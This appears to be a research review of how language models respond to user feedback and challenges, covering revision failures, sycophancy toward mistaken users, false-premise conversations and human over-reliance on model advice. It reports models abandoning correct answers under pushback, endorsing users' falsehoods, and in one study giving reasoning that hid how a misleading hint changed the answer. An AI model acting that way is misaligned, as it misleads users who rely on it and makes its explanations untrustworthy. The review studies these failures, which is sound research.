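Anyone who tested DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without feedback would find them about equal, or DeepSeek slightly better. Yen and colleagues simulated a buyer who tries the four models on ten coding tasks and then uses the best one with feedback. The model chosen by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of new tasks on average, compared with 96.8% for the model chosen by Seq@3.

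Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, the gain from extra fresh attempts had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08), though the interval is wide (−0.47 to +0.31), so a moderate relation remains possible. Similarly, in RefineBench, GPT-5 initially met every requirement on 27.5% of problems, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 18.7%, but after four rounds of feedback Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% and GPT-5 reached 79.0%.

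### How revisions fail

Models sometimes respond to feedback by resubmitting the same answer. On the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the feedback showed the function name that the tests required. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code twice more, then wrote in its fourth attempt that the names did not match but kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback, renamed its function and passed.

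Other revisions change something that nobody had complained about. GPT-5.2 was playing a side-job adviser, with instructions to decline unrelated questions, when a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that it should have declined, but GPT-5.2 failed this requirement all five times. It kept arguing the point about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to commissions.

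To find out how common this is, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. Of these revisions, 22% satisfied none of the requests, 34% satisfied some, and 44% satisfied all. A second model agreed with Claude's labels on 80% of a sample, but agreement was noticeably weaker on the specialist reasoning tasks, and no human checked the labels.

A revision can follow all the feedback and still fail, because fixing one problem may break something that worked. GPT-5.2 had to write a podcast review that met 18 requirements and critique its own review after each attempt. The first version failed four requirements, and later versions failed three, two and then one. The fifth fixed the remaining failure but broke a requirement that the previous version had met, so it still failed overall.

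Even a low rate of such damage matters. On the specialist reasoning tasks, about 2% of the requirements met in the first attempt failed in the best later attempt. Suppose a task has 18 requirements, one of them still fails, and repairing it has a 2% chance of breaking each of the other 17. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.98^17, or about 29%. A user therefore needs to check the whole answer again after a correction, not just the corrected sentence.

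### What the feedback has to contain

The clearest evidence comes from the specialist reasoning tasks, where graders score an answer against a list of requirements. Pooling results from five models, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first attempt failed and measured what share the best later attempt met. The share was 36.5% with fresh attempts and no feedback, and 34.4% when the model was told that it had failed. A written critique from a model that had not seen the list gave 36.8%, no better than trying again, while a critique from one that had seen it gave 73.8%.

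However detailed the critique was, it helped here only when its writer knew what requirements the answer had to meet. On the coding tasks, a bare failure message raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores by 17 to 26 points, apparently because the model could work out why a program had failed. The same message changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. A vague "that's wrong" may therefore be enough when a strong model can find its own mistake, but may not help any model that lacks information about what the user wants.

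Lee and colleagues reached a similar result with 34 models and 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer counts as right only if it meets all of them. Two of the models also worked under an intermediate condition, in which they saw the full checklist but did not learn which items they had failed:

| | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, full checklist shown | Fifth answer, failed items named |
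|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

For both models, roughly 70% of the gain from full feedback came from being given the criteria. With the criteria, they could do much of the work. Without them, they mostly confirmed their earlier answers. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text shrank by 69.7% after its first answer, and by the third answer the model was largely checking that its earlier solution was consistent.

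The feedback lists the same items the grader will use to judge the next answer, so a model can reach 95% simply by following the list. When Lee and colleagues named only half of the items, the models fixed those but struggled with the rest, which suggests that they treat feedback as instructions and don't infer from it what else might be wrong. Small models had trouble even with the full list, and Llama 3.1 8B ended at 30.1%.

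Many chat systems shorten long conversations to save space, which can undo some of the benefit of feedback. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, the success rate fell by 14.4 points on the medical questions and by six to seven points on the specialist reasoning tasks and the research reports, though it barely changed on coding and instruction following. The model still had the latest feedback in full, so the loss must come from what the summary left out of the earlier attempts.

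### What users can tell a model that it cannot find by itself

A model that corrects an error after a user objects might have found it on a second look without the objection. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) test for this by asking a model to improve a faulty answer with and without the user's comment.

For the main experiment they took 500 difficult questions with good answers and had a model damage each answer in four ways. One version of an answer about databases, for example, loses the condition in a deletion command, so that it would delete every user and not just the inactive ones. The researchers then supplied feedback at three levels of detail, and a judge model checked whether the revision had repaired the damage:

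| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a mistake | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the mistake is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle rows come from a smaller sample, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B than its table. Gemini 3 Flash found most of the planted errors unaided. Full feedback cut the remaining failures by about two-thirds, from 13.7% to 4.4%.

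In 1,000 comments from real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70 to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are much less certain than those for planted errors, because the judge's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of only 0.24 on real conversations, compared with 0.81 on planted errors (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Real conversations also have no known right answer, so the judge could only assess whether a revision did what the user had asked, even if the user was mistaken.

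Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models prefer repaired answers to unrepaired ones. For planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only with feedback, they showed both versions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preferred the repaired answer in just 54.6% of cases. When Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, it chose the repaired one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix.

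A model tends to miss the same errors when it judges answers as when it revises them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as evidence that users provide information the model does not have. Part of the explanation may simply be that revisions made without feedback more often polish the style, which the judge seems to favor. Either way, a second AI model's judgment is a poor substitute for the user's on errors that such models overlook. An automatic judge may also mislead developers who train models on user comments into thinking the comments are useless.

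The study probably understates how much information only the user has. The researchers removed comments that expressed one person's wishes, such as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan, and their filter discarded about half of all comments. A model can't discover such a preference by rereading, nor can it discover facts the picture doesn't show, such as which of two mugs belongs to the user.

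### Images, video and sound

Seq@K and the experiments on planted errors used only text, and RefineBench replaced its 46 images with written descriptions, so it is unclear how far their results apply when a user says "look at the handle again". A model that has misread a picture may need to re-examine it, and understanding the feedback better does not guarantee that it will.

*Deep Interaction* (2026) comes closest to repeating InterFeedback with newer models. It tests a method for intervening in a model's reasoning on science questions, many of them with images, and reports average relative increases of more than 25% in both the pass rate after one correction and the correction rate. The models differed in how closely they followed corrections, and Gemini, whose initial scores were moderate, followed them particularly well. But the corrections were written by software that had access to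 the reference solutions, so they were considerably better informed than most users' corrections would be.

Feedback on a generated picture can be based on comparing it with a target. In the image game run by Hakimov and colleagues, one model tells another how to redraw a picture. Automated judges preferred the last drawing by the best pair, GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5, to its first drawing more often than not. When GPT-5.2 could write longer instructions, the final pictures improved but the preference for them over the first drawings weakened, probably because a longer first instruction leaves less to correct.

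The most discouraging results concern video. Subedi, Bazzani and Al-Halah (2026), in *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback*, study people searching the recordings of a camera they wear. Someone asks where they put the mug, the system returns a clip, and the user replies that it was earlier and that they mean the big blue mug. A clip counts as correct if the time it shares with the true one is at least 30% of the time that the two cover together. On recordings from a collection called Ego4D, the results were:

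| System | Correct first clip with feedback | Change from the question alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UniTime, a video-language model | 19.9% | −5.2 |
| UniTime after training on feedback examples | 21.7% | −3.4 |
| GroundNLQ, a specialised search model trained on the same examples | 29.6% | +0.6 |
| GroundNLQ with an add-on for feedback | 33.1% | +3.3 |

UniTime lost more correct clips than it gained when it received accurate feedback, and training did not fix this. The text experiments would predict the opposite, since UniTime is built around a language model. Subedi and colleagues think that adapting it to video weakened its ability to follow feedback. The test was also harsher than an ordinary conversation in one respect, because the feedback often described a wrong clip that the researchers had sampled, not necessarily the one the system had chosen.

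The add-on scores every few frames of the video for how well they fit the feedback, and the search model focuses on the parts with high scores. During training, the add-on learns from three kinds of clue: what the right clip contains, what it does not contain, and whether it comes before or after the clip the user has just seen. When trained on only one kind of clue, the add-on did best with "before" and "after". This makes sense because a single word such as "earlier" can rule out half of a long recording. Even with all three kinds of clue, two-thirds of the answers were wrong.

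Commercial models may do better than UniTime. On 100 difficult questions from Ego4D, feedback raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 14.0% to 15.7%, which Subedi and colleagues do not consider a significant improvement. On a second collection, however, Gemini gained 2.7 points, the same as another specialised model gained there with the add-on. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, so newer ones may use such feedback better.

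The evidence for sound is only indirect. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) covers audio as well as images and video, but its feedback is written by a model, and such feedback can repeat the original error. For example, a model may mention a boat when describing a photograph that shows only a wakeboarder, because the two usually appear together. A critic that examines the photograph and the description at the same time may accept the boat as well. The paper proposes extracting facts from the input before looking at the answer, then repairing the claims most likely to be false. This may improve automatic feedback on recordings, but it does not show whether a model that has misheard a sentence will accept a correct objection from the person who said it.

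### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments use a model in place of the user, because people are slow and expensive. The substitute is usually better placed to correct the model than a real user would be. GPT-4o had solved every question on which it gave feedback in InterFeedback, the successful critics in Seq@K had read the grading list, and the corrections in *Deep Interaction* came from reference solutions. A person who asks an app about a medicine label they cannot read has no comparable knowledge of the answer, so their objections may be vaguer and may be wrong.

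Subedi and colleagues directly compared human comments with generated ones. Eleven people took the role of the camera wearer and wrote 500 comments on 271 pairs of a question and a wrong clip. They were told to guide the search without giving the answer. Their comments raised the share of correct first clips by 5.8 points, about two-thirds of the 8.6-point gain from generated comments on the same examples. The ratio was similar when a correct clip anywhere in the system's first five counted, with gains of 34.4 points from human comments and 50.0 from generated ones.

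The gap between generated and human feedback is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose examples on which generated feedback had already worked, which guaranteed that the generated comments would do well. A second batch of generated comments might have done worse. In a fair comparison, the researchers would choose the examples before trying either kind of feedback. The volunteers were also watching somebody else's recording, and a person looking for their own mug might remember details that would make the feedback better.

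Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results point the other way. Feedback helped Gemini 3 Flash by 19 points in real conversations and by nine points on planted errors, though the real problems were harder and the judge was far less reliable on them. Results with simulated users can't simply be discounted to estimate results with real users.

Models can also rate answers differently from people. For *InterMT*, a collection of long conversations that mix text and pictures, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people and leading models rate the same exchanges. The models agreed with people about 60% of the time on single replies and markedly less often on whole conversations. A simulated user built on such a model may stop objecting when a real user would still be dissatisfied, particularly late in a long exchange, and an experiment that relies on it would then record a success.

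## What models do when the user is wrong

Users sometimes object to correct answers because they misremember something, misread a label or have a different object in mind. In the accuracy formula, *b* is the probability that such a mistaken challenge leads the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Two rates instead of one

When someone challenges a model's answer, the model should change it if it is wrong and keep it if it is right. The correction rate measures how the model handles challenges to wrong answers. The error introduction rate measures the share of right answers that become wrong after a challenge. A test needs both kinds of challenge, because challenging only right answers gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers, and challenging only wrong answers favours a model that always changes them.

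Final accuracy can hide the difference too. In this example, with invented numbers, a tester asks two models the same 100 questions and challenges every answer:

| | Firm model | Yielding model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at first | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 2 (10%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right answers at the end | 78 | 78 |

The tie disappears when users challenge only some answers. If a careful user objects to half of the wrong answers and one in 20 of the right ones, the yielding model ends with about 86 right answers and the firm model with 81. If a confused user objects to half of the right answers and one in ten of the wrong ones, the yielding model ends with 73 and the firm model with 78.

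*Not One Belief* (2026) traces much of this research to Sharma and colleagues (2023), who showed that sycophancy was common across commercial assistants. Other early work found that asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) observes that such studies mostly count how often models abandon right answers and rarely also report how often they correct wrong ones.

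### A false description, repeated

A user's question can contain a mistake even when the user isn't disputing anything. For example, someone might ask whether the bus on the tracks is at a station when the picture shows a train. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,080 conversations of this kind, one per image, and tested 20 models on them.

Each conversation has ten questions about one object. The first three describe it correctly, and the other seven repeat the same false description. The error concerns the object's identity (a train is called a bus), an attribute (red stripes are called blue) or its location.

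The main measure, CorrTP@K, is the share of false descriptions up to turn K that the model corrects in its reply. CorrTP@10 covers all seven false turns. Two AI models judged the replies, and the score averages their verdicts. On a sample of 360 replies, the AI judges agreed with two of the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

| | All seven false turns (CorrTP@10) | First false turn | Last false turn |
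|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 69% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 37% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 7% | 8% |

The models corrected between 1% and 69% of the false descriptions, and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 corrected far fewer than the older GPT-4.1. Part of that gap may come from the researchers' limit on reply length, which for GPT-5 may also have counted hidden reasoning and cut some answers short. On average, the models disputed only about 1% of the accurate descriptions in the first three turns, so the high scores do not come from objecting to everything.

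For half of the models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the first and last false turns. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest drop, at 16 points. CorrTP@K understates such declines because it is cumulative. GPT-5.4 scores 29% over all seven turns, although the share of descriptions it corrected had fallen from 37% to 27% by the last turn.

A decline is not necessarily a fault. A model that has already said twice that the vehicle is a train may reasonably answer the third question without repeating the correction, and people also accept an inaccurate name if it picks out the right object. The turn-by-turn rates don't separate conversations where the model had already corrected the user from those where it never did.

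Ma and colleagues do not treat a missing correction as sycophancy, because the model may have overlooked the error, or it may have understood what the user meant and answered the question. The models corrected about 56% of identity errors and 41% of attribute errors but only 15% of location errors. In one example, the user wrongly said a pizza was near an oven and asked what colour its crust was, which doesn't depend on where the pizza is. When the researchers tried other wordings on 30 images, the models still corrected location errors least often, but the order of the other two types was less stable.

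A false description matters more to someone who cannot see the picture, because leaving the error uncorrected seems to confirm it. A model can correct the error and still help. In *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026), another test with false premises, the expected response answers the question directly and explicitly corrects the wrong detail. When a user in *FPCO-Dialog* asked whether a "cat" had its mouth open, Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that the animal was a dog and then answered the question.

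### A user who disputes the answer

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 models respond to open disagreement. Each model judged whether an image showed something morally wrong. The user then disagreed without giving new evidence, and the model saw the image again and had to give a second verdict with a one-line justification. The images were 1,264 pictures of real situations from the Moralise dataset and 600 synthetic ones from MM-MoralBench.

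On Moralise, the challenge lowered the accuracy of all 13 models, significantly for 12 of them. On MM-MoralBench, it significantly raised the accuracy of four models and made no significant difference to the other nine.

The rate at which models switched sides leaves out right answers that became "undecided". GPT-4o had the lowest rate on Moralise, changing from one verdict to the other on 2.5% of the images, or about 32. Yet it lost 264 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. Most of the lost answers must therefore have become "undecided", a category that grew from 22% to 45% of its responses.

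Two of the four models that improved on MM-MoralBench after the challenge did so by calling all or nearly all of the images morally wrong, not through more accurate judgments. Qwen2-VL-2B called every image morally wrong. Because half of the images carry that label, its score rose from 33% (calculated from the published counts) to exactly 50%. Qwen3-VL-2B called 99% of the images wrong.

Most models also scored below 50% on this dataset, which is worse than guessing between two equally common labels. This may be partly because the researchers left out text that came with the original images. Moral labels are more open to dispute than the identity of a train, so a user who disagrees with one is not necessarily wrong.

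### Why the same challenge can help or hurt

When a tester challenges every answer, *d* and *f* in the accuracy formula both equal 1. The break-even accuracy, below which challenges help, is then *r*/(*r* + *b*). Lee derived the same rule for text models and checked it on multiple-choice questions, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

The table applies the rule to three models from the moral-judgment study, using its published counts and rates, and to two of Lee's models on ARC, a set of science questions:

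| | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B, Moralise | 61% | 61% | 72% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, Moralise | 78% | 17% | 50% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, MM-MoralBench | 33% | 85% | 67% | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86% | 4% | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 77% | 13% | 37% | 74% | 75% |

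InternVL3.5-38B corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it abandoned of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell nine points because it started with 771 right answers and only 493 wrong ones. Qwen2-VL-2B abandoned 85% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose 17 points because it started with so few right answers.

When a question has only two options, every changed answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A model that changes its answers at random has equal rates of repair and damage, so its break-even point is a starting accuracy of 50%. It would lose accuracy on a dataset where it started above 50% and gain accuracy on one where it started lower. The opposite results on the two moral datasets could therefore occur even if the models reason about both in the same way.

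The length of the reply also matters. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's reply to 96 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the model repaired 12% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8% of its right ones on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With up to 1,024 tokens, it repaired 43% and spoiled 14%. The challenge's effect on accuracy went from a loss of 1.3 points, too small to be significant, to a gain of 5.7 points. Rabby and colleagues allowed only one line of justification, so their results may understate how many errors a model could repair in a longer reply, although Lee's models were small and were given no images.

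### When the user has evidence the model lacks

In all of these tests, the user disagrees without adding any information. A person in the room may know a lot that the model can't see. If a model answers from a photograph that a mug is empty, and the user looks inside and sees coffee, the model should change its answer even though it read the photograph correctly.

How much an objection should count depends on how often this kind of user objects rightly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a challenged answer is wrong is

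(1 − *a*)*d* / ((1 − *a*)*d* + *af*)

The user in the first worked example of the accuracy formula objects to half of the model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, a challenged answer has a 56% chance of being wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, that chance falls to 21%, and the model should usually keep its answer after checking it. A user who is looking at the object itself might instead object to 90% of the wrong answers and only 2% of the right ones. A challenged answer from the 95% model would then have a 70% chance of being wrong, so the same objection can call for the opposite response.

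Models respond to who is making a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models exam questions with a claim that supported a wrong option, and varied the source of the claim. The models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that a tendency to please the reader does not fully explain the changes. The experiment is only indirect evidence about users who can see the situation first-hand, because it used exam questions in text.

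Models may even give too little weight to real evidence when it comes from a user. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, showed four small text models a passage that supported the right answer. The models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers on average when the passage appeared as a reference note, but between 40% and 56% when it began with "I think", as the user's own claim. The phrase may have made the user sound unsure, so part of the drop could be reasonable caution.

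Models have reason to defer to users, who can often see, touch or measure things that the model has only one photograph of. A model is also less useful if it disputes what users can easily check for themselves, such as what is in their own kitchen. And a model that resists users' mistaken claims can also reject correct ones. Among the models that Shapira and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim on 21% of questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's claim only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the claims in this comparison were correct.

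The case for firmness is that people need a model most when their own belief is wrong, as when someone who cannot read a medicine label is mistaken about the dose. A model that gives in removes what may be the only warning, and the user can still overrule one that stands firm. Giving in can also be hard to undo. *Flattery in Motion* (2025), a study of video models, found that models that had explicitly endorsed a user's falsehood were the least likely to accept a later correction.

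These arguments conflict less if a model can state its disagreement and leave the decision to the user. It could report what the photograph appears to show, acknowledge that the user has the better view, and say what would settle the question. That works only if the user notices the disagreement, and models often obscure it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which includes an experiment with 300 crowdworkers, found that models in several languages surround their objections with affirmative phrasing. It also found that an objection's wording and structure are related to how well it corrects people's beliefs. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession, although it abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

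### Remedies

One remedy is to ask the model to look at the image again, and Rabby and colleagues tried two versions of this. The first was a prompt that told the model to reason step by step from what was visible and not to change its verdict just because the user disagreed. The second discarded the conversation and had the model judge the image five more times, with small changes such as a crop, a rotation or a mirror image. The majority verdict replaced the original if enough votes agreed.

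| Share of verdicts that changed sides | No remedy | Reasoning from the image | Five fresh looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Moralise | 27.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, Moralise | 65.6% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MM-MoralBench | 6.7% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

The reductions are mostly large, but the scores measure only how often a model changed its verdict. A model that ignored every objection would score 0%, so the results cannot show whether either remedy made the final answers more accurate. The five fresh looks also discard whatever the user said, including any evidence from the room, and a mirrored image would mislead a model asked which mug was on the left.

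There is still a reason to start a new conversation, because asking a model to "look again" in the same one may produce a confident description that draws little on the image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), researchers swapped the image while a model was working on a question and asked it to verify its reasoning. Performance fell by 20% to 55%, although the models did about equally well on both images when shown each separately. The earlier text apparently kept them from making proper use of the new image.

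Users also can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal that a hint changed its answer. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified a shape as purple, but answered "red" when a misleading hint pointed to red. Its reasoning presented red as what it had seen and did not mention the hint.

Confidence is a more promising guide, since models tend to abandon low-confidence answers. But Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%, even with room for a full reply. Lee tested a method that adjusted the model's internal activity so that it kept its answer whenever a predictor classified that answer as right. The method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With a perfect predictor, the gain would have been 6.9 points, so the main obstacle was identifying which answers were right.

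A model could also ask for the user's reason. A true reason can help, as the supporting passages in the study by Ma, Zou and colleagues show, but a plausible false one makes a mistaken user more persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced performance by 34% on average when they came with a justification taken from another model's mistaken solution, compared with 11% and 7% when they were presented in two other ways. The models didn't ask for the reason in either experiment. Asking is likely to help most when the model can check the reply, for example by requesting a second, closer photograph.

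Simple instructions have had mixed effects. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference in Lee's test with short replies. The anti-sycophancy prompts that Shapira and colleagues tried made models adopt fewer of the user's claims, but also fewer claims from reliable sources.

Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training both skills at once worked better, but in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two still did not improve together.

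Other results suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. In *EchoBench* (2025), which tests models on medical images, more sycophantic models were not always more willing to accept an explicit correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested text models on 1,000 questions that they had first answered wrongly. After ordinary training against sycophancy, the models accepted only 27 to 47% of the user's correct suggestions. A method that accounts for the model's uncertainty raised acceptance to between 65 and 80%, and the models still resisted wrong suggestions.

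## Relying on the model too much or too little

Whether a model gives in to an objection or stands firm, the user still has to decide what to do with its final answer. Users also accept many answers without objecting. In some settings, though, they often disregard the model's answer, which the accuracy formula doesn't account for.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as an internal state that may lead to reliance, and reliance as behaviour that a researcher can observe and measure. The two often go together, but not always. A blind person may doubt an app's reading of a medicine label and act on it anyway because there is nobody else to ask. A driver may trust a navigation system and still take a different road because she prefers it.

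Over-reliance is a result, and automation bias is one possible cause. The blind users who accepted wrong readings of microwave panels over-relied on their app, but automation bias may have played no part, because they had little other evidence. A clearer case of the bias is an experiment at Volvo Cars, described in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Someone who always believes a machine over their own eyes also has the bias, but it causes no mistakes as long as the machine is right.

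### Four outcomes

A person can accept or override advice that is right or wrong, which gives four outcomes:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Right decision | Over-reliance |
| The person overrides | Under-reliance | Error caught |

If a question has only two possible answers, a person who overrides the model's wrong answer always gets the right one. With more than two, someone who rejects the model's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one or decline to answer.

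Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which of these outcomes has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives right advice on 75 of 100 two-option questions. Its developers try two new ways of displaying the advice, and both raise the accuracy of people's decisions from 60% to 70%:

| | Original display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 50 | 65 | 50 |
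| Wrong advice overridden (of 25) | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Display A raises people's acceptance of right advice from 67% to 87% and of wrong advice from 60% to 80%. They are no better at telling the two apart, but they do better overall because most of the advice is right. With display B, they accept as much right advice as before and catch twice as many errors.

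The difference matters when the questions get harder. If the model is right on only 40 of 100 questions and people keep the same habits, accuracy will be about 51% with the original display, 47% with display A and 75% with display B.

### Judging the price of a used car

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured all four outcomes with a multimodal model in an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications. Three car experts had determined the correct answers without seeing the model's advice.

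The model, GPT-5.1, assessed every listing three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the separate photograph and specification verdicts, some saw a short explanation, and some saw both. The researchers selected the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all decisions:

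| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode right advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 20.9 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 66.9 |

The last column shows what the study calls appropriate reliance. It rises by about five points from the plainest display to the fullest, mostly because participants accepted more of the model's verdicts, as with display A. They accepted 64.9% with the plainest display and 74.1% with the fullest. Even if they had chosen which verdicts to accept at random, that increase would have raised accuracy by 4.6 points. Mishra and colleagues likewise conclude that the richer displays made people follow the model more often without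 helping them recognise its errors.

The participants had some ability to spot errors. Across all four displays, they overrode 39% of the wrong verdicts and 28% of the right ones. But with two possible answers, an override helps only if the verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, and only about a third of the overridden verdicts were wrong. An override was therefore more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one.

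Somebody who accepted all of the model's verdicts without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, well above the average for any of the four groups. So the participants relied too little on the model overall, although they also accepted about six in ten of its wrong verdicts. They couldn't learn this from experience, because nobody told them which of their decisions were right. The experiment also had no group that worked without the model, so it can't show whether the advice improved people's decisions.

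### Agreement that carried no information

For half of the listings, the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. For the other half they conflicted. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves, so neither agreement nor conflict said anything about whether to believe it. People reacted to agreement all the same:

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
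| Verdicts agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted more correct advice and caught fewer errors. Agreement between assessments based on different information can look like confirmation from two independent appraisers, but both assessments came from the same model, which could apply the same mistaken idea of what such a car is worth to the photographs and to the specifications. Both also took the asking price into account.

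Showing participants a conflict between the separate verdicts changed almost nothing. That was the right response in this experiment, because a conflict did not make the overall verdict less reliable. In a working system it might, and people who ignored it would then miss a useful warning. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for reliability, but they have not tested this. They also did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts, so some may have missed the conflict.

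The results for wrong advice depend on just 16 listings, eight in each half. A few unusual cars could have affected them considerably.

### Wrong answers about films

Following the model was usually a good idea in the used-car experiment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) created the opposite situation with six questions they wrote about minor visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* or the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose these questions because people find them hard and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered them wrongly almost every time. Such details seldom appear in the online text that language models learn from.

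The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Some participants had access to the model and others did not, and everyone was free to decline any question. In the first four experiments, participants with access chose whether to consult the model. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. These are the results when no money depended on the answers:

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
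|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live model) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (recorded wrong answers) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Overall, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers they would have given on their own.

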